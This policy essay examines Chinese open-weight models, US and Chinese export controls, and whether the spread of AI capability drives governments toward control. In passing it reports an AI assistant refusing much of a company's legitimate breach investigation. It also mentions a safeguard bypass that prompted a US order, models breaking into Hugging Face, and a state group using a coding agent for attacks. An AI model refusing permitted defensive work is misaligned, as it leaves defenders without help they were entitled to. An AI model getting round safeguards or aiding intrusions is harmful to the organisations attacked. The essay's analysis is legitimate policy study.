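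Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) compares a ban to America's tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says raised prices and reduced innovation at home while Chinese cars spread abroad. The comparison works for prices but is weaker for security, because an agency can keep a car off its premises more easily than it can find a hidden flaw in a million lines of code. The commentary also dismisses the alleged security threats as having "little to no supporting evidence", but the tests by Booz Allen and CAISI provide some, though it is limited and both organisations have their own interests.

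A stronger argument against banning downloads of Chinese models is that American researchers would know less about the flaws in software that the rest of the world was using. Hirundo, for example, could find and remove the bias in Qwen3-Coder only because it had the weights.

The argument about defenders' access is the most persuasive because it rests on a real incident. According to Brookings, Hugging Face's staff used Nvidia's quantised copy of GLM-5.2 when Claude refused much of the work of investigating the July break-in. That was a single case, and Anthropic could adjust its safeguards or give trusted defenders a less restricted model. The security-research exception in the China FIREWALL Act shows that its sponsors saw part of the problem, though it would apply only to government users. But a company under attack can't wait for a supplier to approve an exception to its safeguards. It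 needs a capable open model, though not necessarily a Chinese one.

### Who would gain

Nearly everyone in this argument has money at stake. Tom's Hardware explains that Nvidia gains when customers run open models themselves, because these customers, unlike Google and Amazon, have no chips of their own to use instead. Microsoft and Amazon rent out servers that run these models. The start-ups want to keep their supply of cheap models. Coinbase, which signed the joint statement, was already relying on Chinese models. Developers of closed models would gain customers from a ban, which is why Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, questioned whether the big labs' support for openness was genuine.

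The administration only partly sides with the closed labs. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. That fear would explain why it left open models out of the August framework. It could also explain the delay over the Entity List, but the wish to avoid a quarrel with Beijing explains that delay at least as well.

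An American open model as good as Kimi would change the argument, since start-ups and defenders would lose little by giving up Chinese models. In early October Reflection AI, an American start-up, released its first open-weight model, Beam, which has 501 billion parameters, less than a fifth as many as Kimi K3. Nvidia has invested about $800 million in Reflection and was reportedly discussing a larger role, according to CTB with Zhou Zhou. Reflection signed the July statement against restricting open models, although it would be among the first to benefit if Washington restricted only Chinese ones.

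## Does the spread of capability make governments seek more control?

Washington and Beijing both tightened their control over AI in 2026, the year in which Chinese models came closest to American ones. Events in 2025 and 2026 only partly support the claim that governments become more inclined to treat AI as strategic infrastructure as more countries can build or run near-frontier models. American controls on models mostly followed a jump in the models' hacking ability, and Washington would probably have wanted them even with no Chinese lab close behind. But the spread of capability gave China something worth restricting, and it gave countries that depend on foreign suppliers an affordable fallback.

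### What strategic infrastructure means

Governments treat power grids and satellites differently from most products in three ways. They secure the supply, for example by keeping spare power stations ready or paying for their own satellites. They require a license to run a grid or launch a satellite. And they restrict what foreigners may own, buy or connect to.

By this standard, no government yet treats AI fully as strategic infrastructure. The United States has restricted foreign access to chips since 2022 and restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models for 18 days, but American developers need no licence to train or release a model. China's draft catalogue would require licences for some model exports, but not for foreigners' use of a model through an API. Securing supply is the most common of the three, and 56 jurisdictions outside the two leading countries have government-backed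 projects. The terms used to describe AI policy are also changing. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) describes Beijing's policy as "infrastructural statecraft".

Governments give power grids special treatment because hospitals and factories stop when the power fails. Few essential services depend on advanced AI to that extent. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* found that adoption lags decades behind invention in many uses where safety is a concern. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. Governments that already treat AI as infrastructure are therefore acting mainly on what they expect it to become.

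### Four ways diffusion could lead to control

| Mechanism | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Guarding a lead | A government values being ahead. The closer a rival gets, the sooner a leak could let it draw level. | The government restricts what the rival can buy, copy or hire. |
| Replacing restraint with law | A government can rely on the restraint of a single supplier. With many suppliers, one careless company is enough to release a dangerous model. | The government replaces informal promises with binding rules. |
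| Fear of misuse | The more people can use a capable model, the likelier it is that one of them will attack something. Voters expect governments to prevent attacks. | The government limits who may publish, host or use such models. |
| Building at home | A foreign government can cut off a dependent state. Open weights and falling costs make an alternative affordable. | The dependent state funds and protects its own AI. |

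Guarding a lead through secrecy becomes less useful as the lead shrinks, because a leaked model can save a rival no more time than the rival's current lag. If that lag falls from seven months to one, so does the most the rival can gain from a leak. A government might then do better to sell its technology widely while customers still prefer it. The Trump administration tried this with its AI export programme of July 2025. A year later, after Kimi K3 came out, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) described American policy as being at a crossroads.

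The argument fits China better, because its labs have only recently had much that foreigners want. As Tan (2026) observed in *China wants the world to use its AI*, China spent four decades learning from the world and now has to decide how much of its own knowledge to share.

Replacing voluntary restraint with law works only if the law covers careless suppliers. An American statute would bind OpenAI but not Moonshot, so each new foreign developer reduces the share of the problem that American law can solve. Voluntary restraint can also work while only a few companies lead. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading American developers have let the government approve customers for their most advanced systems, although no statute requires this.

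Fear of misuse can be justified even if restriction is not a good response. Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A frontier target is the best model of the day, which only a few companies can afford to train. A fixed-capability target is a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack the power grid. Preventing misuse means controlling a fixed level of ability, and the cost of reaching any such level falls quickly.

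Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on AI misuse would become more intrusive and less effective in the same way.

The spread of capability also weakens the motive for *building at home*. A ministry that can choose among five similar suppliers in five countries has little reason to pay for a sixth. The memo by Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance suggests that countries mostly want "AI agency", the ability to make choices in their own interest, and regard complete self-sufficiency as unrealistic. It also reports that the June shutdown made foreign governments worry more about an American "kill switch" than about the dangers of the model.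 Fear of losing access seems to be the stronger motive, and open weights make it cheaper to act on.

### Does diffusion make control pointless?

The spread of capability can also support the opposite conclusion. If anyone can copy a capable model, and companies in several countries sell similar ones, no government can withhold the technology, and AI becomes an ordinary commodity. Just Security's *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power* calls the American focus on chokepoints "a strategy designed for a world that no longer exists". The essay accepts that export controls still delay China in areas such as chipmaking equipment, but argues that they can no longer determine who leads in AI.

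The Biden administration accepted part of this argument in its January 2025 rule on model weights. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that the exemption for closed models weaker than the best open one applied even above the threshold of 10^26 operations. The rule used the number of training operations as its measure of power, according to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*. If *C* is the number of operations for a closed model and *C*(open) the number for the most advanced published one, the closed model needed a licence only if

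*C* ≥ 10^26 and *C* ≥ *C*(open).

If a company had published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed American model trained with 2 × 10^26 would have been free of the controls. Developers could also build on open weights without a licence if their extra training used no more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of *C*(open), whichever was higher.

The exemption would have worked badly for Chinese models because they take so little computation to train. DeepSeek trained V4 Pro with about 10^25 operations, so publishing it would not have raised the threshold. An American model trained with 10^26 operations but no better than V4 Pro would still have needed a licence, even though anyone could download V4 Pro.

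The same rule was much stricter about chips, which can't be copied by download. It required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions for allies and small orders. It also covered closed models that foreigners trained abroad on controlled American chips. In the fact sheet *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the White House promised not to hinder the publication of open weights but also wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails". It gave up controlling weights that people could already copy and moved its effort to hardware.

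Even if AI becomes a commodity, governments may still control it. Electricity from one power station is as good as electricity from another, but governments still regulate the companies that generate and carry it because so much depends on the supply. Governments could likewise have good reasons to secure the supply of AI and license large operators, even if AI spread so widely that nobody could be denied access to a model.

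### What the dates show

If the spread of capability drives control, governments should tighten control after rivals gain ground, even when the best models have not become much more dangerous. If danger drives it, they should tighten control after the best models improve, however far behind rivals are. These explanations are hard to separate because rivals' gains and improvements in the best models usually happen together. In mid-September 2026, ABC News' *China closes the technology gap with the US* (2026) reported that China was catching up while both governments were expressing concern about AI's risks. The most informative periods are those in which either rivals' position or the best models changed much more than the other.

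| Period | Rivals' progress | The most dangerous abilities | What governments did |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–May 2025 | DeepSeek's R1 alarmed investors | Models mostly assisted human hackers | Washington dropped its rule on model weights but restricted the H20 chip |
| April–June 2026 | The best open-weight models were still 16 points behind in mid-June | Mythos Preview found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser | Washington arranged testing, ordered voluntary reviews and cut off Anthropic's models; Beijing began talks on limits |
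| July–August 2026 | Kimi K3 cut the gap to 3 points | OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face | Washington debated limits on Chinese open weights but adopted none |
| September–December 2026 | The gap widened again | American labs released stronger models | Washington agreed the accord with six companies and restricted remote access to chips; Beijing proposed its export catalogue |

The first period counts against the claim, because the US government relaxed its policy on models after a rival had made obvious progress. BIS, the export-control agency, told its officials not to enforce the January rule and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. But a new president had taken office that January, which may explain the change better than anything DeepSeek did. The government also became stricter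 about chips in the same months.

R1 cannot be why the Biden administration wrote the rule either. The White House fact sheet mentions ten months of talks with companies, Congress and foreign governments, so work had begun by about March 2024. The rule itself, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), gives two reasons for controls. One is to preserve American leadership. The other is that more capable models are expected to help people carry out cyber attacks and develop weapons, which would apply even if no rival were catching up.

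The events of spring 2026 most clearly support the danger explanation. In March, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that within 18 months the best public models had gone from making almost no progress in an attack on a simulated company network to completing more than half the steps. Woodward and Rogoyski report that a full attempt cost about £65. Mythos Preview followed in April. Washington acted on American models within weeks, although Chinese labs were still well behind. A way around an American model's safeguards reportedly triggered the June order.

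An earlier case also shows why Washington might control American models regardless of what China can build. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding agent to attack about 30 organisations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, and a small number of the attacks succeeded. The attackers got access through ordinary commercial accounts, so stopping them would have required better control over an American service.

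July provided something close to the reverse test. Kimi K3 nearly caught up with the best American models on a general index but was still clearly behind them at hacking, one of the most dangerous skills. Washington responded mostly with debate. The White House had other reasons to hesitate, including trade relations with Beijing and lobbying by companies that used Chinese models, so this is only moderate evidence that a rival's progress is not enough to produce controls.

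Governments became stricter in the autumn even though the gap was growing again. But rules take months to write, so officials may have been responding to an earlier, smaller gap. Officials in Beijing reportedly began their draft in the first half of the year, and Washington may have prepared the remote access rule while the gap was small. The remote access rule was clearly aimed at China's progress, so it fits the first mechanism better than the measures on American models do.

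China's motives were mixed. Two people familiar with the summer talks told Reuters that officials were deeply worried that the United States might use Mythos against Chinese interests (The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, 2026). Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, said that China needed its own Mythos. The officials and Zhou feared a capability that the United States had and China lacked, so its wider spread would have reassured them.

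But Chinese officials also wanted to keep domestic technology from leaving. The Straits Times reports that they investigated Manus and other AI start-ups that had moved abroad, to find out whether they had broken export laws. The spread of capability contributed directly to this, because a country without near-frontier models has nothing comparable to protect. Until its labs caught up, China could not have put much pressure on foreigners by withholding its models. By 2026 it had become the second government with this power.

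Four periods and two governments are a small sample. Washington may also have acted in June because it expected other countries to catch up soon, which would fit the claim that the spread of capability makes governments seek more control. The chip controls of 2022 were certainly meant to prevent a rival from catching up. But if expected spread counts as well as actual spread, almost any control at any date would confirm the claim. Rising danger better explains the timing of controls on American models, and rivalry better explains the timing of controls on chips.

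### What the thresholds reveal

The thresholds that governments choose are further evidence of what worries them, because each responds differently to other countries' progress.

| Measure | Which models it covers | What happens as foreign or open models improve |
|---|---|---|
| US rule of January 2025 | Closed models with at least 10^26 training operations and no fewer than the best open model | Coverage can shrink |
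| China's draft, computation test | Models with at least 10^26 training operations | No change |
| China's draft, ranking test | Models in the world's top ten | Fewer Chinese models qualify |
| US order of June 2026, voluntary review | Models whose hacking ability the National Security Agency considers high enough | No change |

China's ranking test suits a government that wants to protect its lead better than one that fears misuse, because a model that can break into a hospital's computers can still do so after ten other models overtake it.

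A computation test is simpler, because a developer can count operations before anyone has tested the model. But it becomes a worse measure of danger each year. Woodward and Rogoyski report that better methods halve the computation needed for a given level of ability about every eight months. An ability that takes 10^26 operations now would take

10^26 × (1/2)^(24/8) = 1.25 × 10^25

operations in two years, an eighth of the threshold. A government worried about that ability would have to keep lowering the threshold, which would bring in more and smaller developers. This is Toner's uranium problem in numbers.

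The American test of models' hacking ability measures danger most directly, though it is classified and the review is voluntary. The test still applies to a model after a Chinese lab releases a similar one. The choice of test supports the explanation that Washington's measures on American models were a response to what those models could do.

Two of the four thresholds depend on other developers' progress and loosen as those developers advance. Officials would have had little reason to write rules this way if the spread of capability simply made governments want more control. But China's ranking test also gives that claim some support, because it could apply to Chinese models only because some of them had become good enough to reach the top ten.

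### Encryption, satellites and the Cold War

Woodward and Rogoyski recount that American export law in the 1990s treated strong encryption as a weapon because officials feared that hostile states would use it to hide their messages. The government also proposed "backdoors" that would let it read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released encryption software. The controls failed because researchers published the methods, programmers shared the code, and companies wanted to sell secure products. By 2000 the government had dropped most of the restrictions.

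Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan discuss this episode in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. Protesters wore T-shirts printed with the code of an encryption algorithm to show how absurd it was to treat such a short text as a weapon. The comparison with AI works well for a small open-weight model that runs on a laptop. It is weaker for Kimi K3, which needs a cluster of expensive chips, so a government can still limit its use by controlling hardware or hosts. It fails for a closed model on its developer's servers, since protesters have nothing to copy. Another difference is that encryption mainly protects its users, while a model that finds software flaws can help an attacker as much as a defender.

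The history of GPS supports the argument that dependent states build their own systems. The United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000, and after that it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, that possibility was enough to make others spend tens of billions of dollars on their own systems: Galileo in Europe, BeiDou in China and a restored GLONASS in Russia. European governments did this despite decades of alliance with the United States.

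But in this case the possibility of an American cut-off came first, and the technology spread in response. Jin and colleagues describe something similar in phones. After Huawei lost access to parts of Google's Android system, it developed an open operating system that other companies could build on. If AI follows this pattern, controls and diffusion will increase together, even though diffusion was not the original cause.

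The satellite comparison also has limits. A national AI model falls behind much faster than a navigation system does. But a state that wants only a fallback can get one much more cheaply in AI, because it can download an existing model, which no country could do with GPS.

The third precedent is the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or COCOM, through which Western countries jointly restricted sales of technology to the Soviet bloc. Joint rules made sense because several members could make the same goods, so a ban by one would only have sent customers to another. The spread of capability among suppliers gave governments a reason to add laws, much as the second mechanism suggests. COCOM's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, still coordinates controls on goods with both civilian and military uses.

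COCOM's members, however, were allies with a common adversary. The two countries that supply nearly all frontier AI are each other's main rivals, so an agreement between them would be more like arms control than an embargo. Woodward and Rogoyski also note that COCOM restricted machines and blueprints, which customs officers could inspect, while the June 2026 order restricted access to a running service. Washington issued that order alone, and it affected allies as well as adversaries.

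### Resilience before restriction

Kapoor and Narayanan argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that if governments try to prevent misuse by keeping capable models scarce, each advance will force them to add more controls. They might begin with chip controls, then need licences for new models and limits on open weights, and perhaps restrict where researchers may travel. Some of these controls already exist. Beijing has stopped some AI researchers from travelling, and Washington's June order applied to Anthropic's foreign employees.

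Kapoor and Narayanan's alternative is resilience, the ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. They compare AI with automated tools that for years have found software flaws far faster than people can. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders had better access to their own systems and used the tools to fix flaws first. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to help schools, hospitals, power companies and small agencies do the same with AI, and to pay outside experts for reporting flaws. They admit that the transition was not smooth in the early days of the internet, when teenagers could for a time bring down major websites.

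Other analysts have reached similar conclusions. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argued that controlling the spread of AI would become less feasible as the number of developers grew. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* predicts that AI security will resemble fraud prevention more than nuclear non-proliferation. In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that they expected highly capable models to remain widely available, and that resilience "must become central".

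Toner gives restriction a larger but temporary role. She calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", when governments know what is coming and can prepare. Modest limits, such as keeping the newest models private for a while, can lengthen the buffer. She still supports chip controls to limit how many players can train frontier models. Based on the British AI Security Institute's tests of GLM-5.2, the buffer for hacking was roughly four to seven months in mid-2026.

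Four to seven months is enough time to fix known flaws in a popular browser, but not to replace the old systems in a country's hospitals. Woodward and Rogoyski note that poorly funded organisations with outdated software may face stronger attackers without being able to use AI defences. Toner accepts that adaptation may fail if several new threats arrive within a few years. Resilience therefore can't fully replace restriction, but it has one clear advantage as models spread, because a repaired system is safer against every attacker, including those using a model no government controls.

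Governments may still prefer restriction because it is easier. A commerce secretary can send one letter to one company, as happened in June. Resilience requires money from legislatures and cooperation among thousands of organisations, and Kapoor and Narayanan think the US government is bad at this kind of work. If they are right, the next dangerous model will probably lead to new restrictions whether or not other countries can build one like it.

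The spread of capability could also change what governments worry about. The memo by Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance found that most middle powers think much more about dependence than about catastrophic misuse. It suggests that this could change if widely available models caused serious damage across borders, for instance by disabling critical infrastructure. Governments that now want protection against being cut off by the United States or China might then want both countries to impose stricter controls.
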